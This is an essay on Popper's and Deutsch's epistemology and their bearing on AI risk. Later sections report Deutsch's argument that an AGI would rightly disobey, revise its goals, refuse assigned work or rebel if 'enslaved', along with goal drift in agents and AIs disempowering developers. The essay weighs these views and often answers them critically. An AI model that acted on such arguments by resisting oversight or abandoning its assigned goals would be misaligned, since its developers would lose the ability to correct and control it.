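# Error Correction as the Engine of Progress: Popper, Deutsch and the Argument over AI Risk

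## How knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism

Critical rationalism is a theory of knowledge that the Austrian-born British philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) developed over most of his working life. Popper held that nobody can justify a theory by showing it to be true or even probable, but that knowledge still grows because people propose theories and then criticise them. The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, later extended this view. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2011) argued that all progress, moral and political as well as scientific, comes from the search for good explanations. He and many of his readers use these ideas to reject predictions that artificial intelligence will destroy humanity. Their argument relies on an account of how people find and correct mistakes, and the hardest case for that account is a mistake that would leave nobody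 alive to correct it.

### Induction and refutation

Popper began with the problem of induction, which David Hume posed in the eighteenth century. People expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it has always risen before, but it doesn't logically follow that it will rise again. Adding a principle that the future resembles the past doesn't solve the problem, because the evidence for that principle also comes from past cases.

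Deutsch (2011) also argues in *The Reach of Explanations*, the opening chapter of his book, that repetition does not even determine what people expect. Before 2000 he had seen thousands of calendars, every one with a year beginning in "19", yet at midnight on 31 December 1999 he confidently expected a "20" because he knew how calendars work. His observations alone fitted "always 19" just as well as "19 until the end of 1999".

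Popper avoided the problem of induction by looking for refutations of theories instead of support for them. A single black swan refutes the law "all swans are white", but a thousand white swans do not prove it, because the next may be black. More generally, suppose a theory T implies an observation O. If O fails to occur, T is false, but seeing O does not establish T, since false theories have true consequences too. Scientists can therefore guess a law, deduce what follows from it and look for a consequence that fails, without using induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes the contrast that struck the young Popper, between psychoanalytic theories that could only ever be confirmed and Einstein's theory, which had consequences that could have refuted it.

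Refutations can also be wrong. The black swan might be painted, and an experiment might fail because of a faulty instrument. Deutsch stresses that every test relies on other theories, including theories about the measuring equipment, and the mistake may be in one of those. This leads to fallibilism, the view that any of our ideas may be mistaken and none is beyond criticism. Fallibilists expect even their best theories to contain errors, so they have a reason to look for them.

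### Popper's four steps

Popper (1966), in *Objective Knowledge*, condensed the process into a formula:

P1 → TT → EE → P2

P1 is a problem, TT is a tentative theory, EE is an attempt at error elimination (mostly through critical discussion), and P2 is the new problem that results. The title of Popper's *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962) refers to the middle two steps.

The discovery of transmutation illustrates the scheme. Around 1900 physicists knew that uranium gives off radiation with no visible source of energy, and they could not explain how (P1). Chemists held that no element can turn into another, but Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy conjectured that uranium was spontaneously turning into other elements (TT). The two views make different predictions about a sealed container of uranium, because radium can appear inside only if elements can change. In Deutsch's telling radium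 did appear, and chemists had to give up a theory that every earlier experiment had confirmed (EE). Deutsch simplifies the history, since the pair's first evidence came from thorium, but the logic is the same. Physicists then faced the stranger problem of what atoms are made of, if one kind can become another, and where the energy comes from (P2). Work on that problem eventually explained why stars shine.

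Popper thought the best measure of progress in a science was the distance between P1 and P2 in depth and unexpectedness. He also drew a branching version of the scheme, in which several rival theories each lead to their own new problem. If the new problem is just the old one in another form, the theory has only shifted the difficulty, and critics may treat that as a decisive objection.

Popper applied the same four steps to evolution. A species' way of reproducing is a tentative solution to the problem of survival, and if it fails, the species dies out. He compared theories to organs that grow outside our skins. People can refute a theory without harming whoever proposed it, which is much of the advantage criticism has over natural selection.

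### Removing bad rulers

Popper applied the argument to politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He asked how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage. He thought the question political philosophers had asked since Plato, who should rule, was misleading because any answer will sometimes put fools or tyrants in charge. He judged a system of government by whether citizens can remove bad rulers and bad policies without violence. On this view, a policy is a tentative theory and an election is a way to eliminate errors. An election can do this without revealing the will of the people or picking the ablest candidate.

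In *The Bright Side*, an extract from his chapter on optimism, Deutsch lists "who should rule?" among the demands for prophecy that he thinks hold societies back. Elsewhere in the book he turns Popper's point into a moral rule against blocking the ways people correct errors. A country can suffer years of bad government and still meet this standard, as long as its citizens keep the means of ending it. But the standard would not cover a policy whose damage nobody can undo, since voting out the politicians responsible would not repair the damage.

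### Good explanations

Popper used testability to distinguish science from non-science. Deutsch agrees that scientific theories must be testable, but he does not think testing explains why science succeeds, because testable claims have always been common. For example, a prophet's prediction that the sun will go out next Tuesday is testable, but when it fails, the prophet can pick a new date without anyone having learned anything about the sun.

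The prophet lacks an explanation, which Deutsch defines as a statement of what is there, what it does, and how and why. Someone who has watched the cups-and-balls trick many times can predict that the cups will turn out to be empty, but would need to know how the trick is done to tell whether it would work with lighted candles in place of the balls.

Explanations are common too, though, and most are bad. Deutsch calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary while still accounting for what it explains. His main example is the seasons. In the Greek myth, Hades, god of the underworld, abducts Persephone and binds her with a magic seed to a contract to return to him every year. While she is away, her mother Demeter, goddess of agriculture, grieves and makes the world cold. The myth is testable. It implies that winter comes everywhere at once, which is false because Australia has summer during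 the Greek winter.

But the Greeks would have learned very little from the refutation. They could have replied that Demeter drives the warmth away from herself and that it collects in the south. Deutsch invents another version, in which Persephone escaped and returns each spring to take revenge, filling the underworld with cool air so that its hot air rises into our world. This version fits the same facts, though it reverses half the plot. Explaining winter doesn't require a seed, a contract or these particular gods.

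In the modern account of the seasons, the Earth's axis is tilted about 23 degrees from the perpendicular to its orbital plane and keeps pointing the same way as the planet orbits the sun. For half the year the northern hemisphere leans towards the sun, so sunlight strikes it more directly and each square metre of ground collects more heat. The size of the effect follows from geometry. Ignoring the atmosphere, noon heating at a northern latitude L outside the tropics is proportional to cos(L − 23°) at midsummer and cos(L + 23°) at midwinter, a ratio of roughly three to one at 50 degrees north. People can check parts of the account separately, for example by observing that a surface at a slant to a fire warms less than one that faces it. Nobody can replace the sun with the moon in this account, because the moon's position in the sky does not repeat once a year. If travellers had found that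 winter came to both hemispheres at the same time, no small change would have saved the theory. Deutsch concludes that testing a theory is worthwhile only when it is hard to vary, because only then does failure force people to think of something new.

The same rigidity gives a good explanation what Deutsch calls reach, the ability to solve problems beyond those it was created to solve. Astronomers proposed the tilt of the earth's axis to account for the sun's changing height over the year. With a little knowledge of heat, the tilt also explains the seasons, and with no further change it explains why they are opposite in the two hemispheres and why the summer sun shines at midnight near the poles. Deutsch imagines an ancient astronomer who has never left the Mediterranean and dislikes these consequences. He could insist that the theory gives the right dates for the seasons at home and that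 they fall on the same dates everywhere else. But if the tilt does not cause opposite seasons in the south, it cannot cause the seasons in Greece either, and the theory becomes only a rule of thumb for their dates. People discover a theory's reach only after they have the theory, so Deutsch does not regard reach as a form of induction.

### How hard is "hard to vary"?

Deutsch offers no way to measure how hard an explanation is to vary. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, pointed out that nobody had formalised the idea and that it depends on which alternatives one allows. If one allows unlimited additions and deletions, any explanation can be turned into any other, so all are equally easy to vary. Counting an explanation's parts doesn't work as a measure either, because "Demeter did it" has hardly any parts and is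 very easy to vary.

Elton suggested ways to measure two kinds of variability. Internal variability is how far a theory can change while its predictions stay the same. He would gauge it by the size of the "Rashomon set", the collection of models that fit the data about equally well. External variability is how much a model has to change to fit new kinds of data. He proposed measuring it with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. But someone still has to choose the class of models before measuring the Rashomon set, and a critic of Deutsch would dispute that choice.

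A Popperian can reply that anyone who demands a measure is asking for an authority that fallibilists have already given up. Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, repeats Popper's remark that there is no criterion of truth, or even of probable truth. Critics compare a theory only with the rivals that somebody has thought of. Popper allowed them to do so from many points of view, the decisive one being how well a theory solves its original problem. "Your theory is easy to vary" then becomes a criticism like any other, and whoever makes it should be ready to produce a variant that solves the problem equally well. Nobody has produced such a variant of the axis-tilt explanation of the seasons, although anyone can invent one for the Persephone myth in a few minutes.

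This answer seems fair when the gap is that wide. It helps less when two informed people each find their own explanation tight and the other's loose, especially if no experiment will decide between them soon. They can then only keep arguing, and they may not reach agreement. Barnum (2012), reviewing *The Beginning of Infinity* for *Physics Today*, accepted that science replaces false theories with ones closer to the truth but thought it far from settled how this works.

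### Error correction in machines

Deutsch finds a physical counterpart to this in computing. An analogue device, such as a slide rule, represents a number by a continuous quantity like length or voltage. Heat and friction disturb the quantity a little at every step, and the device can't distinguish the resulting error from a correct value, because 0.51 volts is as legitimate as 0.50. If each step can add an error of size ε, the total after n steps can reach nε. Random errors partly cancel, but their total still grows roughly as ε√n, so noise eventually swamps the result of a long enough calculation.

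A digital device uses only separated values, say 0 volts and 1 volt. After each step, a circuit resets anything below half a volt to 0 and anything above it to 1. This removes a disturbance of a tenth of a volt before the next one arrives, so small errors never build up. Occasionally a larger disturbance flips a digit, and engineers guard against that with redundancy. If they keep three copies and take a majority vote, and each copy fails independently with probability p, the vote fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is about three in a million when p is one in a thousand. *The Future of Computation* also recommends discrete variables as protection against small fluctuations, and notes that designers can keep the error rate low but never reduce it to zero.

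A process of unlimited length needs this protection, so Deutsch argues that universality arises only in digital systems. A universal computer can run any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. Deutsch (2018), in *The Mathematicians' Misconception*, credits the nineteenth-century inventor Charles Babbage with seeing that his Difference Engine, which could calculate only polynomials, needed just a few more features to become universal. The resulting Analytical Engine, which was never built, would have been able to compute any arithmetic function to any finite precision. A universal computer can also simulate any physical object to any desired accuracy, which Deutsch regards as a fact about the laws of physics. In 1985 he used quantum theory to prove a version of this for a universal quantum computer. He believes that people have their own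 kind of universality, as explainers.

Deutsch's claim that universality must be digital is better read as a claim about what can be built and kept running. *Universal Analog Computation* (2025) proves that a universal system exists among continuous systems that are nondeterministic, meaning that the present state does not fix the next one, and analyzes why deterministic ones fall short. Deutsch can accept this theorem because it is about mathematical systems, whereas he is concerned with physical machines in a noisy world.

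On the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler, Deutsch described human thought itself as error correction. The comparison with computers is loose, because a circuit restores each voltage to one of two values its designer chose in advance, while a scientist has no list of permitted answers and has to guess the standards of criticism along with the theory. Computers prove that correction can keep up with error over very long runs, but not that people will keep up with their own errors.

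### The principle of optimism

Deutsch's most general claim, which he calls the principle of optimism, is that all evils are due to insufficient knowledge. *Book Review*, a reader's summary, quotes his argument in full. For any physical change, in a given time and with given resources, either a law of nature forbids it or people could achieve it with the right knowledge. If no law forbade a change but no amount of knowledge could ever produce it, that permanent failure would be a regularity in nature. Every regularity has an explanation, which would be a law of nature or a consequence of one, so a law would forbid the change after all.

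The argument depends on the premise that every regularity has an explanation. To get from possible changes to evils, Deutsch also needs his explicit assumption that no prohibition imposed by the laws of physics is necessarily an evil. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* raises an objection most readers will share, questioning whether Hitler, Stalin and Mao did what they did for lack of knowledge. Deutsch can answer that they did, if knowledge includes moral knowledge and other people's knowledge of how to stop a tyrant. But the more he counts as knowledge, the harder the principle is to refute, and a critic might fairly ask whether it has become easy to vary.

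Deutsch pairs the principle with two statements he suggests carving on stone tablets, that problems are inevitable and that problems are soluble. They are inevitable because our knowledge always contains mistakes and, as in Popper's scheme, each solution creates new problems. They are soluble in the sense that no law of nature prevents people from gaining the knowledge they lack.

None of this guarantees success. Deutsch presents optimism as a way of explaining failure, on which people fail because they did not know enough in time. He retells the story of a condemned prisoner who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. Within the year the king might die, or the prisoner might, or the horse might talk. The prisoner might also persuade the king to repeal the law, or learn a conjuring trick that makes the horse seem to speak. The prisoner cannot know today what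 ideas he will have next month, so it would be a mistake to plan as if no useful one will come. It may not come, and then he will die even though his problem could have been solved.

Deutsch guesses that several earlier civilisations had periods of optimism and open criticism, and that every such period except our own soon ended. An admiring *Book Review* on the blog Deep Dish accepts the motto but still says there is every chance that humanity will end up under authoritarian rule or bomb itself back to the Stone Age.

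## Universal explainers and the limits of machine minds

Deutsch's claims about AI follow from his view that people are universal explainers, beings that can create and understand any explanation that can be understood. He uses "AI" only for programs that pursue objectives somebody has set for them, and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for programs that create explanatory knowledge and choose their own objectives. He expects someone to build an AGI one day and thinks it will be a person with the same mental range as any other person.

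### From physics to minds

The argument has four steps:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical object.
2. A brain is a physical object, so some program does everything a brain does, including thinking. AGI is therefore possible.
3. A brain is itself a universal computer, so with enough time and memory it can run an AGI's program.
4. An AGI can therefore differ from a person only in speed, in memory and in what it happens to know, and people can use the same technology to add speed and memory to their own minds.

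Deutsch concluded in *The Beginning of Infinity* that "there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind as such". He expected more automation, faster thinking and eventually add-ons for the brain, but he predicted that artificial scientists and mathematicians would never use a concept that people are inherently unable to understand.

In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)* (2023), the podcaster Joseph Walker asked Deutsch to defend the first two steps. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, accepted that a universal machine could in theory hold a conversation, solve physics problems and change a baby, but doubted that engineers would get to AGI by building one. Deutsch agreed. A universal computer comes with almost none of the knowledge it needs for these tasks, and someone has to create that knowledge before anyone can write the program. So the argument shows that the program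 exists, in the way that an unwritten novel exists among all possible strings of letters, but gives no method for finding it.

The third step faces the objection that some thoughts might need special hardware. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might understand things we cannot, just as apes cannot understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch answered the objection in *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that any specialised part of a brain affects the rest only by sending electrical signals and changing chemical concentrations, so an artificial device that computed the same signals and concentrations could replace it. If someone were born without the part of the brain needed for love, he said, such a device would let that person love. On this view, people could also add any specialised hardware for thinking that aliens or machines turned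 out to have.

### Computing and understanding

Deutsch also told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if somebody could rewire it neuron by neuron. He thought doing this would be highly immoral because it would put a person inside deficient hardware. If apes have universal hardware too, people must be universal explainers because of the program their brains run. Deutsch therefore needs a separate argument that this program has no limit on what it can explain.

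Participants in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, noticed this gap. One added that no human could give an example of something no human can think of, so the lack of examples proves little. Deutsch accepts that no experiment could refute his claim, which he calls a philosophical theory, but he argues that anyone who proposes a limit has to explain why it exists. Mathematicians have done this for undecidable propositions by proving that no method can settle them. Someone who merely says that some truths may be beyond us has given no more reason to believe it than someone who says that Patel was replaced by a robot a minute ago.

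That is a fair reply to someone who proposes a limit without saying what would cause it, but limited memory is a possible cause. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) compares Deutsch's position to saying that all universal computers are equally capable, even though real ones have finite memory and speed and so fall short of the mathematical ideal. An explanation might have so many interacting parts that nobody could hold enough of them in mind to see how they fit together.

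In his book, Deutsch answers with a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." People have always stored parts of an argument outside their heads. But a pencil can help someone reach a result without helping them understand it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians understand why checking those cases settles the question, but nobody holds all the cases in mind. Deutsch could say that understanding the strategy is enough, and for this theorem he may be right. It is an open question whether every explanation has a summary that fits in a human head. If some do not, people would need the brain add-ons to understand them.

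Speed matters even if memory does not. A person who works at a millionth of a computer's speed needs about 2,700 years to do what the computer does in a day. Deutsch grants that some problems are out of reach for this reason. One of his examples is the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. A universal computer could solve it given unlimited time, but checking every route through 30 cities at a billion routes a second would take about ten thousand times the age of the universe.

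Deutsch again answers that people can speed themselves up. He told Patel that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use that computer or its technology to think just as fast. Patel doubted that this would be easy. Engineers may build a fast computer decades before they can join it to a brain so that the person does the thinking. An AGI is a program, so it could move to a faster machine as soon as there was one. Deutsch's principle of optimism implies only that no law of nature forbids people from catching up.

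### Differences among people and animals

Patel's main objection was that people and animals don't look like two groups separated by a leap to universality. The central claim of his essay *Contra David Deutsch on AI* (2022), as he summarized it, is that the theory cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid. In the interview he cited a literacy survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level and could not reliably total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could have invented quantum computing.

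Deutsch said that brain damage could explain some cases but not a quarter of the population. For everyone else, the obstacle is in the software, meaning their existing ideas and what they want to learn. He compared them to his colleague Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never be motivated enough to learn it. Deutsch's relatives had no wish to learn new languages until they had to emigrate, and then they learned quickly.

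Patel replied by citing twin studies, in which identical twins adopted into different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as the same people's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait that twins share, and that this treatment might produce the similar scores. Patel pointed out that the trait would have to be plain enough for unrelated adoptive parents to react to it, yet no researcher has identified it. Deutsch's proposal is possible, but it is a poor explanation by his own standard, because almost any unknown trait would fit it.

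He didn't need it, though. Pinker explained to Walker that heritability measures how far genetic differences account for the differences within a group of people. It doesn't measure what any one of them could learn. Genes might strongly affect how fast people learn without changing the range of what they can eventually learn. Pinker added that identical twins raised together correlate at only about 0.5 on many traits, so something besides genes and a shared home matters a great deal. Deutsch thinks it is creativity. The twin studies therefore don't refute universality, but they make it less useful for predicting what people will achieve, since two people with the same potential range can achieve very different things in a lifetime.

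The dispute about animals is over whether creativity comes in degrees. Patel described a cat that learns, without seeing another cat do it, to open a door by climbing on a counter and jumping onto the handle. To him this looked like conjecture and test on a small scale. He suggested that if a cat's creativity is limited, human creativity might be limited too, though less narrowly. Deutsch attributed the feat to a very sophisticated program in the cat's genes. He said that a wolf chasing a rabbit dodges trees in a pattern it has never seen, but that another wolf would do the same in the same circumstances, and that wolves don't tell stories about the chase.

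Deutsch's comparison with the next wolf doesn't help him much, because he describes himself as a computer program, and a person restarted in exactly the same state would presumably also do the same thing again. He could reply that wolves inherit their program as a species, while each person builds their own. Storytelling is better evidence for a sharp boundary, because animals that manage far harder feats of movement don't tell stories.

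### Losing to an equal

Even if Deutsch is right about all of this, it doesn't follow that people are safe from machines. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2022) made this point in the comments on *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, replying to a reader who had raised Deutsch's argument. In an earlier book, Häggström had answered the argument by saying that people have plenty of cognitive shortcomings now, whatever they might one day overcome, and that a robot army able to exterminate humanity would be unequal to us in at least one important sense. He added in his reply to the reader that if universality protected people from defeat, he could not lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion.

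The reader answered that Deutsch never claimed universal explainers cannot be wiped out. This is correct, since the passage denies only that there can be superhuman minds. But it removes most of the comfort people take from the passage, because those who expect AI to kill everyone don't have to assume it will have thoughts we could never understand, only that it will think of the winning plan first.

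Häggström could beat Carlsen by using a chess program, as a Deutschian might point out. But the program would choose the moves, and Häggström might not understand them until long after the game, if ever. He would also need to have the program when the game began.

The same reader quoted the Popperian writer Elliot Temple, who thinks that an AGI running on a processor a thousand times as powerful as a brain would be very roughly as good as a thousand people. Temple meant this to make the AGI sound less alarming. But if all that power went into speed, the AGI could do a year of human thinking in under nine hours. People have beaten groups larger than a thousand before, but an opponent that could do a year's preparation overnight would probably be harder to beat.

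### Runaway self-improvement

Many predictions of disaster assume that an AI will redesign itself, use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again, and quickly surpass humanity. Deutsch told Walker that he found this one of the least plausible parts of the story. To get better hardware, an AI has to do science, and its experiments take time however fast it thinks. Pinker had just made a similar point about medicine, where researchers have to wait for a clinical trial to learn whether a treatment works.

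They are right that knowledge of the physical world cannot arrive instantly, but the delay may be smaller than they suggest. Suppose experiments take up a tenth of the time in a research programme and thinking takes up the rest. If an AI does the thinking a million times faster and the experiments no faster, the whole programme runs almost ten times faster, a result computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If experiments take half the time, the gain is only twofold. The need for experiments therefore limits the speed of improvement, and the limit depends on the field. It is low in drug development and much higher in software, where researchers test a new idea by running a program, and a faster computer shortens the test as well. Ten years of progress in one year would fall far short of an instant explosion, but institutions that need several years to pass a law would still struggle to respond.

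### Creativity in present-day AI

Deutsch also thinks that the AI built so far is not creative. In his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012, available from the Oxford Martin School), he wrote that the attempt to build AGI had made no progress whatever in six decades. He still held that AGI must be possible, but thought nobody was close to knowing how brains produce new explanations. In his view, the field needed a philosophical advance on that question more than it needed better machines.

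In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, another LessWrong discussion, a reader objected that researchers had made important advances in probabilistic models, including some neural networks. Deutsch could accept those as progress in AI and still deny that they were progress towards AGI. That reply would make his claim hard to test, because a program could keep getting more capable without ever counting as progress towards AGI.

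Deutsch kept to this position after ChatGPT was released. He told Walker in 2023 that he would hate to lose it, but that he didn't think it was creative and saw no sign of AGI on the horizon. Deutsch had put a poem about electrons on his website, and Pinker thought it was pretty creative. Deutsch answered that novelty alone is not enough, since even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before.

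Deutsch's followers often make a simpler argument, that language models only remix the text they were trained on, while people invent explanations that no past data contained. But when Deutsch was asked in Naval's *Deutsch Files III* about the idea that creativity is just recombination, he objected only to the word "just". Humans are made of atoms too, he said, but calling them just atoms leaves out what matters. If human creativity also recombines old ideas, then finding recombination in a model's output doesn't settle whether the model is creative.

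The remix argument also leaves out much of how developers now train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This somewhat resembles Popper's tentative theories and error elimination. The developers still supply the problems and the standard of success, which human scientists have to guess. But the model can learn from successes that appear nowhere in the text it was originally trained on.

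Developers do not have to understand creativity before they can produce it. Evolution involved no understanding, yet it gave humans the ability to explain things. Training a large network also differs from writing a program line by line, so it might produce a creative mind that its makers cannot explain. Deutsch can reply that evolution took billions of years and that nobody should count on similar luck.

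### Mathematics in 2026

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n. Reducing the grid's spacing to one fifth gives each point away from the edge 12 neighbours at distance one, because 3² + 4² = 5², and raises the total to nearly 6n.

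Erdős thought that the number of pairs could not exceed n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. As n grows, the exponent approaches 1, so the number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements with more pairs than this limit allows. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep.

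Mathematicians had reason to be wary of such announcements. People and AI systems had solved roughly 50 other Erdős problems in early 2026, and some of the solutions were no harder than a challenging homework exercise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning with a milestone*. But Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who keeps a website of the problems, warned colleagues not to conclude that all of Erdős's questions were amusing novelties. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, called the solution to the unit distance problem a milestone in AI mathematics, and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

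Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* argues that the problem suited the model. Searching for a counterexample does have an advantage, because a single one disproves a claim about every possible arrangement. But models have also found new proofs. Physics World reports that GPT-5.4 proved another Erdős conjecture, number 1196, in less than a page. Human mathematicians had started from Erdős's probabilistic framing of the problem, and the model took a different route.

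These results refute the claim that AI can only repeat what people already know, since nobody had found the disproof and so no training text contained it. They also count against the stronger claim that AI cannot produce explanatory knowledge, though this depends more on what a proof is. A reader can check every line of a proof and still not see why the theorem is true. In Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model Disproved a Famous Math Conjecture*, a mathematician who took up the problem after the model's success described two views. Some mathematicians think an informal proof is valid only if it explains why there is a formal proof, which is a chain of statements that follow from one another by fixed logical rules. Others think informal proofs contain something that formal ones miss.

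Problem 1196 offers some evidence of the deeper kind of success. Erdős liked to imagine a book in which God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem. After reading GPT-5.4's argument, Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, said it belonged in that book. A proof that short has few parts anyone could change without breaking it, so it comes close to what Deutsch calls a good explanation. Someone who still denies that the model created explanatory knowledge would have to appeal to how it found the proof, because the proof itself would count if a person had written it.

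Deutsch's broader theory is easier to reconcile with the results. Mathematicians could follow the unit distance disproof, which fits his prediction that machines will not use concepts beyond human understanding. Erdős, not the model, chose the problem, and Deutsch's definition of AGI requires a program to choose its own objectives. The results don't show whether people could keep up with an AI that produced such arguments much faster than anyone could read them.

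Deutsch's followers could still say after every new AI success that real creativity is something else, but their claim would then become easy to vary. Some of Deutsch's own predictions are more open to refutation. He told Patel that no AI could have had the idea for the smartphone when most people thought it would fail, while an AGI could. He also predicted in *The Beginning of Infinity* that super-fast AIs would never scan billions of documents creatively for meaning, because they would not want to do such work any more than people do. Language models now search and interpret documents for anyone who asks. The prediction can hold only if that work is not creative, or if models that did it creatively would start refusing.

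## Two objections to AI-safety reasoning: obedient minds and numerical odds

Deutsch expects creative machines to refuse some of the work people give them, and he thinks this undermines much AI-safety research. Many safety researchers work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Deutsch considers alignment a sensible aim for ordinary AI. He thinks aligning an AGI is unworkable, because a mind that can create explanations can also change its goals, and immoral, because such a mind would be a person. He also rejects the common practice of expressing the danger as p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

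### Why an AGI would disobey

In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch compares an AGI with a chess program. Since Alan Turing's first design in 1948, engineers have improved chess programs by confining their search ever more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or to invent a new game. These options are outside a chess program's search, because its designers made it good at chess by excluding them.

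Deutsch concludes that nobody can make an AGI by defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. In his view, an AGI's objectives are ideas like any others, which it creates and improves as it goes along. He adds that nobody could prove, without running an AGI, what it will never think given its initial state.

If Deutsch is right, no developer could certify an AGI's thoughts as safe before switching it on. But a program that can think of anything may still be limited in what it can do. A bank can require two signatures on a large transfer without controlling whether its employees think about theft. People with full rights accept rules like this at work, so Deutsch's argument leaves room for similar checks on an AGI.

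Deutsch argues on moral grounds that an AGI built to serve a fixed purpose would be a slave, and that slaves are entitled to rebel. He told Walker that a slave revolt was the most plausible way for AI to cause doom, though he guessed that people would not make the mistake of enslaving AGIs. He would give AGIs full human rights and raise them as members of an open society. Courts could fine an AGI that broke the law, which would reduce its access to hardware. It could not easily escape by copying itself, because it would have to share its possessions with the copy, including the computer they ran on.

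Deutsch also told Walker that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society, and that people could do better with AGIs if they took the problem seriously. That rate would give about 80 dangerous people in a world of eight billion. But it applies to humans, who share a long evolutionary history and take nearly twenty years to grow up, and Deutsch gives little reason to expect the same rate in minds without that history or long childhood. He also underestimates how much copying matters. Companies already run many copies of one model at once, so if a developer brought up one AGI badly and sold its services widely, every copy would start with the same fault.

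Some safety researchers reach part of Deutsch's conclusion by a different argument. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues for giving AIs some of what they want, partly because the AIs would then gain less by disempowering their developers and partly because people might owe it to them. But developers would withhold these rewards if they noticed an AI acting dangerously. Deutsch thinks such rewards and punishments would damage a creative mind if they came to dominate its decisions.

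### The uranium example

Deutsch gave Walker an example of why a creative machine needs freedom. Suppose that in 1900 someone had built a machine to work out how to produce as much electricity as people would want in 2000. To keep it safe, the builders listed every subject they thought it might need and made it unable to think about anything else. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity, so nobody would have listed the properties of the uranium atom, and the machine could never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch argues that every such list will eventually leave out something essential, because nobody can foresee what knowledge a problem will require. As another example, he pointed out that winning the Second World War took pure mathematics and skill at crosswords.

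Pinker accepted that the machine would need unlimited knowledge but asked why it would need unlimited goals. It could be free to think about every kind of atom and still want only to produce electricity. He relied on an idea he traced to Hume, that what someone wants is separate from how well they reason. He said people could ask a machine for a new melody or a new cure, and it would not want freedom unless someone had programmed it to.

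The philosopher Nick Bostrom named a general version of this claim the "orthogonality thesis." It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Pinker uses the idea to argue that a powerful AI could serve people without resentment, while people who fear AI use it to argue that a brilliant machine could pursue something worthless or deadly. The thesis implies that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, but not which goals are likely.

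Deutsch answered that a fixed goal suits a thermostat, which is not creative. A creative machine in 1900 would have to decide whether to pursue steam engines, electrochemistry or solar energy. It would need values to choose, and if it could not change them, it would reach a dead end once it had explored everything its original morality allowed.

This example does not fully support Deutsch's argument. Steam and solar power are means to the same end, so the machine could choose between them by comparing how much electricity each yields for the money. It could revise its plans many times without changing its final goal.

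A conflict over the goal itself would be a better example. Suppose the machine finds that burning enough coal to meet demand would make the air unbreathable. If its only goal were to produce electricity, it would carry on. To see the smoke as a problem, it would have to care about something else as well, and it would then have to decide how much electricity was worth having. This fits Popper's four steps, in which work on a problem often changes the problem.

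Deutsch has a reasonable case that anything able to solve problems as people do needs several values and some ability to adjust them against each other. But that doesn't mean it must be able to give up every value, since people do creative work all their lives without seriously reconsidering whether they love their children.

The single-minded coal burner also remains dangerous. Deutsch argues that forcing creativity into a "monomaniacal channel" makes a mind worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. His evidence is prehistory, when people capable of creative thought made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years because their societies suppressed creativity. But those societies suppressed new ideas of every kind, whereas a person obsessed with one aim can be very inventive about how to achieve it.

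Changes in the goals of present-day AI agents would not settle the question either. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. An agent can drift in this sense by gradually losing track of its instructions, without criticising them and finding something better.

If Deutsch is right that an AGI can revise all its goals, people who fear AI have another reason to worry, because nobody could count on an AGI to keep the good values it started with. Deutsch hopes that upbringing and open criticism will usually lead it to better ones, but he writes that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". Someone who agrees with him on all this might reasonably prefer not to build one.

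### The comparison with children

Häggström objects that if giving an AGI our values enslaves it, then parents who succeed in teaching children their values enslave them too. The reader he was answering replied that the wrong is in denying a mind freedom of choice and thought. Häggström said that an aligned AGI could think anything a person can. Other people would have chosen its goals, but humans get their goals from genes, upbringing and surroundings, and he still regards his own as his.

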